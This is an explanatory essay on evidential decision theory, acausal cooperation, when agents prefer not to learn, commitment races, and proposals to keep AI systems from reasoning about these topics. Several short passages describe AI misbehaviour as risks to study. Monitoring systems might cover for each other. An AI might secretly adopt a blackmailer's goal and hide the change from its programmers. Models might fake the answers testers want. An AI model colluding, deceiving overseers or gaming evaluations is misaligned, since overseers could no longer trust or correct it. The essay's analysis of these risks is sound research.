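Suppose Alice cares only about how many paperclips exist and Bob only about how many staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 for either. If Alice gives up one paperclip, she can make six staples, and if Bob gives up one staple, he can make one paperclip. With an influence of 0.1 in each direction, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is less than 1, so no deal is possible.

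Then Finnveden adds a vast number of agents like Alice and a vast number like Bob. When Alice decides to make staples, she gets evidence that agents like Bob will make paperclips, but also that agents like herself will stop making them. Almost all of her expected loss comes from those other agents, so her influence on them belongs in the calculation as a cost. If each agent has an influence of 0.2 on those who share its goal and 0.1 on those who don't, the product becomes:

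(0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5

A deal is now possible, even though nobody's influence on the other side has increased. For example, if the two groups are the same size, the staple makers could give up 2.5 staples for every paperclip the paperclip makers give up.

If all four influences were half as large, the result would still be 1.5. A test that revealed only the overall strength of the correlations would therefore be useless to these agents, although such a test was worth 25 cents in the two-person game. They should want to know how much influence they have on agents with other goals compared with their influence on agents who share their goals.

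DiGiovanni's doubt about ECL in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) concerns this ratio. The paper sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If influence across the two groups were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the product would fall to 0.375 and both groups should keep to their own goals.

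### Is there a fact about how much influence an agent has?

It is hard to see what could settle such a disagreement. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain each day can compare her record with the weather. But acausal influence is a difference between two conditional credences, and Alice can make only one of the conditions true. If she helps, she might later find out what Bob did (though not in ECL), but she will never observe what he would have done if she had refused.

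Finnveden gives two accounts of what a test of influence might be. On one, Alice already knows which methods of reasoning would make someone's choices correlate with hers, and she learns from the test which method Bob uses. The result is ordinary evidence about Bob, and two people who disagree about his method can check.

On the other account, Alice already knows everything she will ever know about how she and Bob reason, but she hasn't worked out what conditional credences she should have given that knowledge. The test reads "true" if she would assign a high influence after careful reflection. The same probabilities can describe this case, so the calculations above still hold. But standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and Finnveden expects strange problems if anyone develops the account further.

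The difficulty also affects his conclusions. If influence is only a matter of an agent's own credences, Alice and Bob may reach different estimates from different intuitions, with no fact that makes either one wrong. Finnveden says it isn't clear why anyone should then expect influence to be symmetric. Cases like the circle of three may therefore be common, and the sensible behaviour in the two-person game may be the exception. The threshold for paying in that game was one third, so someone whose intuitive estimate is 0.3 will keep her dollar, while someone whose estimate is 0.4 will send it.

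Even so, not all such credences are equally reasonable. People can test their methods for estimating correlations on questions that get answers, such as how often two similar people or computer programs choose alike when they face the same problem. If Alice's method does well on hundreds of these and Bob's does badly, both of them have some reason to trust hers about a distant agent. They would be assuming that the method still works in a case they can't check, as people do whenever they extend a rule beyond the cases they learned it from. This gives them less assurance than a forecaster has, especially about agents very unlike any whose choices people have observed. Alice can't examine the reasoning of someone in another part of the universe, so in ECL her test will mostly consist of thinking harder about the question.

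## Since 2017: when agents with similar reasoning prefer not to learn

In the circle of three, Alice could safely look at a free test because she had committed to a rule beforehand and could ignore the result. An updating agent makes no such commitment, so after learning something it may do what it would earlier have given something up to prevent. Finnveden treats whoever makes the next decision as the current agent's successor, with the same values but more information. In his sense, an agent avoids information if, when two acts differ only in how much its successor will know, it prefers the one that leaves the successor knowing less.

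He lists three reasons why an agent that follows EDT might do this:

1. Its successor, or correlated agents who share its values, will use the information in ways that serve those values less well.
2. Correlated agents with other values will also learn, and will then do less for its values.
3. Other agents will observe that agents like it gather information in such situations, and will respond badly.

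A genetic test illustrates the third reason. Suppose a woman could take the test before buying life insurance, and the insurer would never know. If her taking it is evidence that people like her usually do, it is also evidence that insurers have noticed and raised their prices. EDT counts this against taking the test, while CDT doesn't, because her taking it doesn't cause prices to rise. The no-prediction assumption excludes such cases, but the first two reasons remain.

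### Choosing a successor

Finnveden knows of only one plausible way for the first reason to arise, and he explains it with agents that build their successors. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a game where each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. The two available programs are one that never pays and an updateless version of EDT that uses its owner's initial credences.

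Alice is almost certain that two updateless programs would act alike. But her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, and she thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Neither the owners nor the programs can observe what the other side has done.

If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will value its options like this:

Pay: 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4

Don't pay: $0

It will therefore pay. The same reasoning leads Bob's program to pay if he deploys an updateless one. Alice foresees all this when she compares the two programs:

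Deploy the updateless program: 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4

Deploy the program that never pays: 0.5 × $10 = $5

Alice deploys the program that never pays. The updateless program's payment would be evidence that Bob's program pays too, but her choice of which program to deploy is not, so her chance of receiving $10 is the same either way. She would make the same choice under CDT.

The programs' decisions can be closely linked even when their owners' decisions are not, because two people who think quite differently could buy the same program.

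Alice would choose differently if she had influence of her own. She should deploy the updateless program if choosing it raised her credence that Bob had chosen it too by more than 0.1, because she would then expect more than an extra dollar from him. In a reverse case, Alice's influence on Bob might be 0.5 when they choose their programs, but the programs would then learn such different things that neither's decision is evidence about the other's. A program that went by its own correlations would keep the dollar. Alice would rather deploy one that pays regardless, because choosing it is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 more to her than choosing one that doesn't pay.

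In both cases, Alice wants her successor to help the agents whose choices correlated with hers when she chose the successor, whether or not their choices correlate with the successor's. Finnveden calls the successor that EDT would choose "son-of-EDT". He stresses that it is not simply an updateless version of EDT, which would use Alice's credences but take into account the evidence its own choice provides. The calculation with the two programs establishes this for one case, and he only suspects that it generalizes.

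The result also depends on the no-prediction assumption. If each program could see which program it was facing, an updateless program would pay only another updateless one. Deploying an updateless program would then be worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50, and deploying the program that never pays would be worth nothing.

### How reading a book can cost a dollar

An updating agent that chooses to learn something is in effect choosing a successor to make its later decisions. Suppose Alice owns an unread book about decision theory and is about to play the same game, in person, with a stranger who has read it. She is 90% confident that he will pay. For now, they reason differently, so her choice is no evidence about his. She therefore plans to keep her dollar and expects $9 on average.

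If she reads the book, she will reason as the stranger does. Her credence that he pays will then be 90% given that she pays, but only 40% given that she doesn't. Paying will be worth $8 and keeping the dollar $4, so she will pay. But he read the book long ago, and her reading it now is no evidence about what he will do. Reading it therefore lowers her expected payoff from $9 to $8, and she should be willing to pay up to a dollar to avoid it.

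The light in Newcomb Coin Toss likewise made the choice evidence about the cheque, which it had not been before. If Alice could commit to keeping her dollar, she could read the book safely.

Learning can also break a correlation, which Finnveden counts as one way the second reason for avoidance can arise. If Alice stops resembling Bob, her successor may stop helping him. She loses nothing if only she changes, but her choice to learn is some evidence that Bob has also chosen to learn and will stop helping her.

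Thinking about cooperation might by itself break the correlation between two people's decisions. A comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* imagines someone who resembles another person, except that only she has adopted this style of reasoning. She may then learn little from her new reasoning about what the other person will do. To rely on a correlation, she needs reason to think it still holds when she takes it into account.

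Finnveden thinks the second reason applies only if Bob has a similar reason to refuse to learn, because otherwise Alice's refusal isn't evidence that Bob refuses. Bob must therefore hope to influence someone by refusing. That person could be Alice or someone else with a similar reason, but Finnveden thinks the chain of motives must eventually lead back to Alice's decision.

### A deal that depends on ignorance

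Learning which agent has something to offer can also ruin a deal, even if it doesn't change which agents resemble each other. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob can give up 1 unit of value to provide the other with 3. Before learning the result, each can leave binding instructions to give if they win, or can look at the result first. Each is certain that the other will make the same choice.

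| | If Alice wins | If Alice loses | Average for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave instructions without looking | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both look first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice looks first | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Without looking, each values the deal at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If both look first, the winner has no reason to give anything, because the loser has nothing to send back. The winner is like the woman in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails, when paying can no longer gain her anything. EDT therefore recommends that Alice refuse to look, and pay up to 1 unit to avoid looking if necessary.

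The last row shows that looking would do her no harm if it gave her no evidence about Bob. She would keep everything if she won, and Bob's instructions would still bring her 3 if she lost. She refuses to look only because her looking is evidence that he looks too. Leaving instructions can be worthwhile even if the correlation is imperfect. Giving lowers her average payoff by 0.5 and Bob's instructions raise it by 1.5, so her influence on him only has to be above one third.

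Ordinary traders can have a similar reason to prefer ignorance, even when their reasoning is not correlated. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considered people who trade claims to future goods without knowing which state of the world will occur. He argued that risk-averse people who had not yet traded would pay a well-informed outsider not to reveal it.

To see why, suppose two farmers think a wet year and a dry year equally likely. One will harvest 144 sacks of corn in a wet year and 16 in a dry one, and the other will harvest 16 in a wet year and 144 in a dry one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. They can agree that whoever has the better harvest will give the other 64 sacks, which leaves each with 80 sacks in either kind of year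 and a utility of about 8.94.

If a forecaster announces the weather before the two farmers agree, the one who expects a good harvest will refuse the bargain. By their credences before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is then back to 8, the same as from a certain 64 sacks. Each would therefore give up as many as 16 of the 80 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they have agreed.

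The farmers gain by sharing risk, whereas Alice and Bob gain because the gift is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In both cases, if the news arrives too early, the winner no longer has a reason to take part.

Hirshleifer also distinguishes private from public information. In one of his examples, everyone starts with the same goods, beliefs and preferences, so they have no risks to exchange. If one person privately learns which state will occur, that person's expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.54. Alice would look in private, but her looking is evidence that Bob looks too, so under EDT she evaluates it much as the farmers would evaluate a public announcement.

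Information can be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. If knowing the result early allowed the winner of Alice and Bob's coin toss to earn an extra 3 units, looking first would be worth 1.5 to each of them, and they should prefer it to the deal made in ignorance. Hirshleifer notes that if people can also change what they produce, an announcement may help them invest in the right things. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models both effects. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but restricts their ability to trade risks. When market insurance works better than self-protection, even free and precise public information can make society worse off.

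In a large world, learning a local result may not end the deal. If the coin lands differently in different places, Alice may win here and still care about what happens elsewhere. Her giving to Bob's cause is then evidence that agents like Bob who have won elsewhere give to hers. News that applies everywhere, such as that agents who share Bob's values have power almost nowhere, does more damage to the deal.

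### Good Twins and Evil Twins

In an example from an online forum discussion, the news does concern the whole universe. The discussion began as an objection to an argument in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (Vallinder 2020) about an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. Vallinder argues that she should usually follow EDT, even if she finds CDT considerably more plausible, because more is at stake if EDT is correct. If many agents elsewhere choose as she does, then under EDT her one-boxing is evidence of good results in all those places, while under CDT only her own boxes count.

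The objection is that some of those agents may want the opposite of what she wants. Agents who share her goals are called Good Twins, and agents who reason the same way but have opposite goals are called Evil Twins. If she thinks either kind is equally likely to be in the majority, the good and bad news cancel out, and the stakes are no longer higher under EDT. One reply is that EDT should then recommend research into which kind is more common, but research changes the correlations.

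Suppose there are 60 Good Twins and 40 Evil Twins. Each twin that takes one box produces 1 unit of what its own kind wants and costs the other kind's goals 1 unit. If all 100 take one box, the Good Twins' goals gain 60 − 40 = 20 units and the Evil Twins' goals lose 20. Assume that neither side gains or loses if all 100 take two boxes.

An Evil Twin would take two boxes if it knew it was in the minority and its choice were still evidence about everyone's. This would indicate that the Good Twins also take two boxes, and its goals would lose nothing instead of 20. But when the Evil Twins learn from the research that they are in the minority, the Good Twins learn that they are in the majority. The two kinds then have different evidence and face different decisions, so neither treats its choice as a sign of what the other will do. Each twin considers only its own kind and takes one box, and the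 Evil Twins' goals lose 20.

The Evil Twins therefore have reason to regret the research afterwards, though they had no reason to avoid it beforehand. Their goals are exactly opposed, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each twin thinks itself equally likely to be on either side. Any rule that all the twins share, including a rule of doing the research, is therefore worth 0 beforehand, unless the research itself uses up something they value. Alice and Bob, by contrast, had a joint gain to lose, because each gift in their deal created 3 units and used up only 1.

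This balance is easily upset. Most twins are of the more common type, so a twin might reason that it probably is too, though philosophers disagree about such inferences. Good Twins may also outnumber Evil ones for other reasons. For example, similar evolutionary pressures may produce both similar reasoning and similar values. Any such imbalance raises the stakes under EDT again, as Vallinder's argument requires.

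### When learning does no harm

Finnveden concludes that, without prediction, updating is not bad for an EDT agent if its correlations with other agents stay the same and it does not learn too much about its own bargaining position. The tip about Eclipse satisfies both conditions. Alice's book violates the first, and an early look at the coin toss violates the second.

He thinks these conditions are sufficient but doesn't prove it. His proof that evidence leaves estimated influence unchanged on average covers only the choice the agent makes before it learns anything, not how strongly the successor's later choice will correlate with other people's. In the book example, Alice's influence on the stranger is zero before she reads, and the proof is consistent with her successor having an influence of 0.5.

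Finnveden also considers the danger that information might make a successor better at pursuing goals that partly conflict with other agents' goals. This alone doesn't worry him, because a successor with Alice's values and her willingness to honour deals would harm others no more than Alice would have approved of. But if the successor already wants to leave a deal, knowing how to escape it could make things worse.

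Finnveden's account also limits which evidence an updating agent will seek. Suppose a test shows how much influence Carol has on Alice. If it bears only on Carol's influence on Alice's present choice, Alice's later self will have no motive to act on the result. If it bears only on Carol's influence on Alice's later self, the present Alice has no motive to provide it. Finnveden thinks Alice will usually want the test only if it bears on both. The test could also cover two different agents, one who can influence her present self and another who can influence her later self, as long as those agents have the same values.

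How much this matters in practice depends on how strong the correlations are before an agent learns more. If DiGiovanni is right that agents' choices correlate mostly with those of others who share their values, an agent that learns more loses little cooperation with agents whose values differ from its own.

### Committing early, or binding the successor

The simplest remedy is to commit before learning. Alice can resolve to keep her dollar and then read the book, if she can keep to that resolution. She and Bob can leave their instructions before looking at the coin. If early knowledge is worth an extra 3 units to the winner, this gives each of them 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, more than they would get from the deal alone or from looking alone. The farmers can do the same, since a forecast no longer threatens their insurance once they have agreed. Finnveden suggests that a larger group might fix everyone's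 bargaining power by current estimates before investigating who values what, though he hasn't shown that this is the best arrangement.

An agent that commits early chooses a policy while it still knows little. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an agent that doesn't trust its updating successor to act on its present preferences, but doesn't want to settle on a policy yet because it expects the successor to have more computing power. The commenter proposes that the agent change itself into an updateless one. Finnveden's game shows a difficulty with this proposal. The updateless program based its decision on what its own payment indicated, and it would have paid a dollar that Alice wanted it to keep.

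Agents may also rush to commit to get better terms. According to *Implications of ECL*, a draft companion to Finnveden's essay, premature commitments are often a gamble that may improve one party's bargaining position but risks leaving everyone with less. The draft suggests that evidential cooperation might discourage such commitments because they are uncooperative. Under the no-prediction assumption, agents gain nothing by rushing, because nobody can respond to a commitment they can neither see nor predict. The danger therefore arises when agents can observe or predict each other, cases that Finnveden's analysis leaves out.

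The other remedy is to choose a successor that bases its decisions on its parent's correlations. It would keep Alice's dollar in the game with the stranger and pay in the case where her influence on Bob was 0.5 but the programs' decisions were unconnected. Finnveden thinks it could still learn more about those correlations, as long as it left the parent's own choice and the effects of that choice out of the evidence, but he doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this.

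The parent's correlations would also not be enough to save the deal over the coin toss. A successor that used them, but also took into account that it had won, would see that Bob has nothing to send and would keep everything. To keep the deal, it would also have to act on the odds from before the toss. Finnveden doubts that this part is very difficult, but he has no neat algorithm for it either.

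Both remedies also have to be adopted before Alice learns whether she has won. If she already knows that she has won, EDT gives her no reason to bind herself or her successor to a gift that can bring her nothing in return.

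## What this implies for the topics AI systems may think about

Alice picked her successor from programs whose decision rules she knew. Developers of AI systems mostly don't write a decision rule. They adjust a network until its outputs score well, and that process determines the rule that describes its later choices. So it helps to know whether EDT describes such a system before asking what the system should be allowed to learn.

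### What training produces

Suppose a learning program plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times. It keeps an average of what each choice has recently earned and gradually shifts towards the choice that earns more. It currently takes one box with probability q.

A predictor might know q, the program's probability of one-boxing, but not what the program will do in a particular round, and so fill the opaque box with probability q. One-boxing then earns an average of $1,000,000q, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. The program shifts towards two-boxing, q falls, and it ends up with $1,000 a round. Another predictor might forecast each choice with 60% accuracy. One-boxing then earns $600,000 on average and two-boxing $401,000, so the same program learns to take one box. It ends up behaving like a follower of CDT with the first predictor and like a follower of EDT with the second.

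Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse proved in 2021 that when the environment responds to such a learner's policy, as the predictor who knows only q does, the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In some environments it will normally fail to settle on any policy. Oesterheld showed in the same year that if an overseer scores each act by the utility she expects from it, the system's behaviour may reflect her decision theory as well as its own. Finnveden cites both papers in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research he would like to see, and thinks that hypotheses of this kind will eventually need experiments to support them.

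MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw decision problems as networks of causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences its decision and also, through the predictor's method, the forecast. Let U be the payoff, D the decision and o whatever the agent has observed. The two theories rate an act d as follows:

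EDT: E[U | D = d, o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), o]

Here do(D = d) means setting the decision from outside, which cuts its link to the decision rule. An ordinary decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast and the payoff, but a decision set from outside is not. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT that sets the decision rule instead of the act, and in which a change to the rule applies everywhere the rule operates. For two copies of one program, this means changing the code that both came from.

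The EDT and CDT formulas also require different data. An agent can estimate the EDT value by observing what similar agents did and what they received. To estimate the CDT value, it may need an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random and no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. Language models learn largely from written records of what people did and what followed, which are closer to the data needed for EDT. This doesn't show that they use EDT, because the same records also contain a lot of reasoning about causes.

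MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect their code or weights. Finnveden studies the kind of correlation that copying creates, but he assumes that no agent predicts another. Inspection makes prediction possible, so his conclusions don't automatically carry over to a system whose weights someone else can read.

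Decision theory also matters for AI systems that never consider distant agents. Some safety proposals have several systems monitor one another, in the hope that each will do best by exposing the others. Systems that treat their choices as linked might cover for each other instead, just as the prisoner stays silent because she thinks her partner will too.

### What a model's answers show

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some have answers that decision theorists of every school accept, while others concern points on which they disagree. The AI models tested varied a good deal on the disputed questions. Those that did better on the undisputed questions tended to lean more towards EDT, and each model's leaning was fairly consistent across types of question. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date.

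Even an up-to-date score for one-boxing wouldn't show whether a model would refuse evidence, because FDT also recommends one box and has no objection to the peek in Viewcomb. To tell the theories apart, a tester would need several of the cases from earlier sections:

| Case | EDT, after updating | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Free peek in Viewcomb | Refuse | Indifferent | Indifferent |
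| Two transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | Leave the $1,000 |
| Letter about termites | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Medical test that is a bad sign | Refuse | Take it | Take it |

If a model's answers all matched the EDT column, they would describe it as avoiding evidence in the way the theory predicts. But the model might give those answers because it was trained on the work of philosophers who defend EDT, even if it would never act that way.

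In the Forethought list, Finnveden proposes ways to narrow this gap. Testers could check whether a model's actions match its advice and its answers about what is right. They could describe the same payoffs in different words and check whether its answers change. They could also make the test situations unlike the training ones. If a model one-boxes in an essay question but takes both boxes when managing an account, its essay is poor evidence of what it will do with money.

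Training a model to give the preferred answers may not help much. Developers can present the model only with situations they know how to stage, but the decisions that worry Finnveden would arise in strange conditions, perhaps after people had lost control of the system. He suspects such training sometimes produces a shallow fix that covers only the testable cases. As a last resort, he suggests training several models in different ways and deploying the one that tests best. He expects this would often fail, for instance because the models might fake the answers the testers wanted.

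There is no firm basis for assuming that a given AI system is an EDT agent, or that it isn't. People who want to restrict what AI systems think about have mostly argued from what could go wrong if a system did reason as an EDT agent.

### Proposals to keep some topics off limits

In *distant SIs*, an undated page about distant superintelligences, Yudkowsky proposes that developers build the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilizations at all, unless they are extremely confident of its values and robustness. An AI that modelled a hostile superintelligence closely enough might in effect be running one, which might then break out. The AI might also become convinced that it was living in a simulation and let the imagined simulators shape its view of the world. If its model of a civilization contained thinking beings, it might harm them in the course of its calculations.

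The AI might also submit to blackmail. In Yudkowsky's example, it works out what a distant paperclip maximizer would do and concludes that something terrible will happen unless it adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Like the termite letter, this threat works only on an agent that would give in after thinking it through. An AI that never models the blackmailer can't give in, so a blackmailer who foresees this gains nothing by making the threat.

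Yudkowsky sees little downside to the exclusion, because he knows of no task for which a limited, human-directed AI has to think about distant superintelligences. In comments on the page, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, says he finds the danger of simulating a hostile mind "really unconcerning". He also thinks researchers need unusually solid arguments before they promote a worry that most of their colleagues will dismiss as crazy. Otherwise, nobody will listen when such a worry turns out to be real. Yudkowsky replies that he has in mind a powerful AI that is designed to hold back but contains a smaller, hostile mind that doesn't. He agrees that he wouldn't lead with this example.

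Finnveden's suggestion relates more closely to free evidence. In *Implications of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023), he suggests preventing early AI systems from thinking about decision theory and acausal cooperation until both the systems and people are more competent. The suggestion is in parentheses and qualified with "perhaps". His reason is that under every decision theory formalized so far, people can be harmed by learning something. People who follow EDT, for example, can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so learning can reduce their influence.

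Delay appeals to him partly because overseers can return to a postponed question later, while learning the answer is hard to reverse. An agent that has seen how the coin landed can't go back to bargaining as if it hadn't. A developer can restore an AI model to an earlier state, which isn't possible with a person, but this undoes the learning only if nobody has kept what the model found out. If its overseers have read the answer, they are now the successors who will act on it, and they can't be made to forget it.

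He returned to the problem in the Forethought list, writing that knowledge about distant civilizations could grow quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development. He argues that it would be wise to work out beforehand which information to welcome and which to handle with precautions. He doesn't specify which information belongs in each group, and he asks for more research on how large the problem would be in practice.

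The Center on Long-Term Risk studies the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff had developed an internal "overseer's manual" to help the people in charge of AI systems prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, and wrote summaries of it for collaborators that year. One summary discusses how AI systems might need to be wiser to avoid such mistakes, which is a different remedy from keeping them ignorant.

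### Commitment races

Alice and Bob lose their deal if they learn too much before they commit, but they could also commit before they have learned enough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that some agents will be under pressure to commit too early.

He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, even threats made only because they were expected to give in. Reputation usually restrains them. A child who hands over his lunch money today invites the same demand tomorrow. But reputation may not be enough if the stakes are very high or few others will hear what happened.

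The game of Chicken shows why such agents hurry. Two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Suppose each driver can commit now or wait, and the payoffs to one of them are as follows:

| | The other commits now | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

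If a driver's credence that the other driver commits now is p, committing is worth 1 − 11p to her and waiting −p, so she should commit if p is below 10%. If each driver thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will commit, both throw out their steering wheels and both lose 10.

In Kokotajlo's argument, moving first means committing before learning what others have committed to, rather than committing earlier in time. This order matters because these agents adapt to every commitment they know about. Each therefore has a reason to stop learning early and commit, although all of them would do better if everyone learned more first. Becoming updateless is a drastic case because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless.

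He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet years later and end up at war.

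These standards can conflict. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If the first has committed to fight for 50 and the second for 67, their demands total 117, and they will fight even though each believes it is only resisting exploitation.

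Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit while ignorant, when the system may be less wise than it would later become. He also considers the objection that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AI systems could make lifelong vows by altering their code, and others could verify these vows more easily. Some systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or might care less about their reputations. And people do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is no government to stop them. Another objection is that a system that falls for "commit before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for acting at once, and so couldn't do much damage. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

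Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he wasn't certain the problem was big. But by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. The argument doesn't depend on EDT. A follower of CDT also gains by throwing out the steering wheel, because that causes the other driver to swerve.

EDT can even slow the race down. Suppose a driver is sure that the other driver will wait if she waits, and has credence d that he will commit if she commits. Committing is then worth 1 − 11d and waiting is worth 0, so she should wait if d is more than 1/11. This supports Finnveden's suggestion that evidential cooperation could discourage hasty commitments, though he adds in *Implications of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that careless thinking about these matters could also make such commitments more common. Kokotajlo thinks acausal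 bargaining makes the race more intense, because many other agents are following one's thoughts and bluffing is impossible, but he has in mind agents that can observe or predict one another. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* suggests that the idea of a commitment race makes little sense for evidential cooperation alone.

### Ways out of the race

One remedy is deliberate ignorance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

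The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers to make failed bargaining less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither side gains bargaining power. In one version, an agent adopts a surrogate goal, which means it genuinely comes to care about something unimportant, such as keeping a certain token intact. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent will then threaten the token, and only the token is lost if the threat is carried out.

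A system that has already made the wrong commitment may be unable to accept such an arrangement, so the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether AI models are inclined to make such commitments. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could help, and attendees stressed the need to test for unambiguously bad behaviour. By the summer, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule these arrangements out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out a method for further tests and a rough account of which commitments are clearly bad.

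The Center is also building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about these arrangements. It has considered encouraging AI systems to think about "open-minded" decision theories, which let an agent revise its plans as its ideas improve. A general ban on AI systems thinking about bargaining and decision theory would hinder this work.

### What a restriction would cost

An AI system needs knowledge to make good commitments. The two systems with different standards of fairness fought because each had committed itself without knowing that the other's standard existed. If they had learned this first, they might have agreed on a rule for choosing between the standards. A restriction that kept an AI system from learning how others bargain, but still let it make commitments, would make such conflicts more likely.

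The system may also have little to lose by learning if it can keep to a plan. Kokotajlo's remark that an AI could make a commitment just by altering its code suggests that it can. This ability makes a race dangerous, but it would also let Alice read her book without later paying the stranger. It wouldn't help against a predictor who rewards ignorance.

Finnveden considers learning harmless when it leaves correlations unchanged and doesn't reveal too much about one's bargaining position. Nearly everything people ask of AI systems seems to meet both conditions. A system that diagnoses an engine fault or checks a proof, for example, learns nothing about what distant agents can offer it. So even if a system can't keep to a plan, his account supports restricting a few kinds of information at most.

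The benefits may also be small. If DiGiovanni is right to doubt that evidential cooperation should guide humans and early AI systems, they have few deals to lose. The commitment race would then be a better reason for caution than the loss of deals that depend on ignorance, because it requires only agents that can make commitments and learn of each other's.

Drawing the boundary would be hard. Yudkowsky admits that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally wonder about aliens, for example when considering why astronomers have seen no sign of them. A developer would have to stop it from pursuing a question that bears on its picture of the universe, and remove its incentive to pursue anything relevant to its goals. Some related topics also have ordinary uses, such as game theory in negotiation and predicting another program's behavior in computer security. Much of the debate about acausal trade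 is on public websites, so a model trained on web text has probably already learned some of it. If fine-tuning produces only shallow fixes, a model might decline to discuss the topic with a tester but still reason about it in situations nobody tested.

Finnveden thinks it is really important that humanity eventually understands these topics deeply, and that careful thought might reduce the risk of bad commitments. He is inclined to leave most of the questions to the future, when people will know more. But someone has to work out which information is dangerous before it arrives, and AI systems might help with that research.

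### Facts, reasoning and commitments

Banning an AI system from thinking about a topic restricts what it learns, what it works out and what it commits to doing. These restrictions guard against different dangers.

Restricting access to facts makes most sense for a particular observation that someone could choose not to make, like the result of Alice and Bob's coin toss. For an AI, an example would be learning how much power its own civilization has compared with others it might cooperate with. Restricting general knowledge makes less sense; Alice needn't avoid learning how coins work, for example.

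A restriction on reasoning limits what a system can find out without any new observation. Alice's book, for example, cost her a dollar by changing how she reasoned. An AI can also calculate some things it would otherwise have to observe. If it can run an accurate model of another agent, it can learn that agent's choice much as the woman in Viewcomb sees into the box. Yudkowsky's worries about blackmail and hostile minds concern this kind of detailed modelling. They are not a reason to stop a system from explaining Newcomb's problem to a student, which a rule against modelling particular distant agents would still allow.

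Restricting commitments addresses the danger Kokotajlo describes directly, and it may be easier to enforce than restricting topics. Overseers can't easily tell what a system has been thinking about, but they can require approval before it alters its own code, trains a successor or gives another system instructions that nobody can revoke. As a warning, Kokotajlo recounts that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

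But the restrictions interact, as Alice and Bob's coin toss shows. Suppose again that early knowledge is worth an extra 3 units to the winner, and that agents who may do both commit first and look afterwards. Each agent's expected payoff depends on what both are allowed to do:

| | May not look early | May look early |
|---|---|---|
| May not commit | 0 | 1.5 |
| May commit | 1 | 2.5 |

In this case, each ban leaves the AI systems worse off, whether or not the other ban is in force. They need a rule about the order in which they do things, and neither ban provides one.

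The example is favourable because Alice and Bob know the terms of the deal and their instructions can't clash. The two systems that fought over 100 units committed before they knew enough. One can infer from the two cases that a system should learn how other agents bargain, then commit before learning how strong its own position is. That order isn't always possible, since a discovery about other civilizations could reveal both at once.

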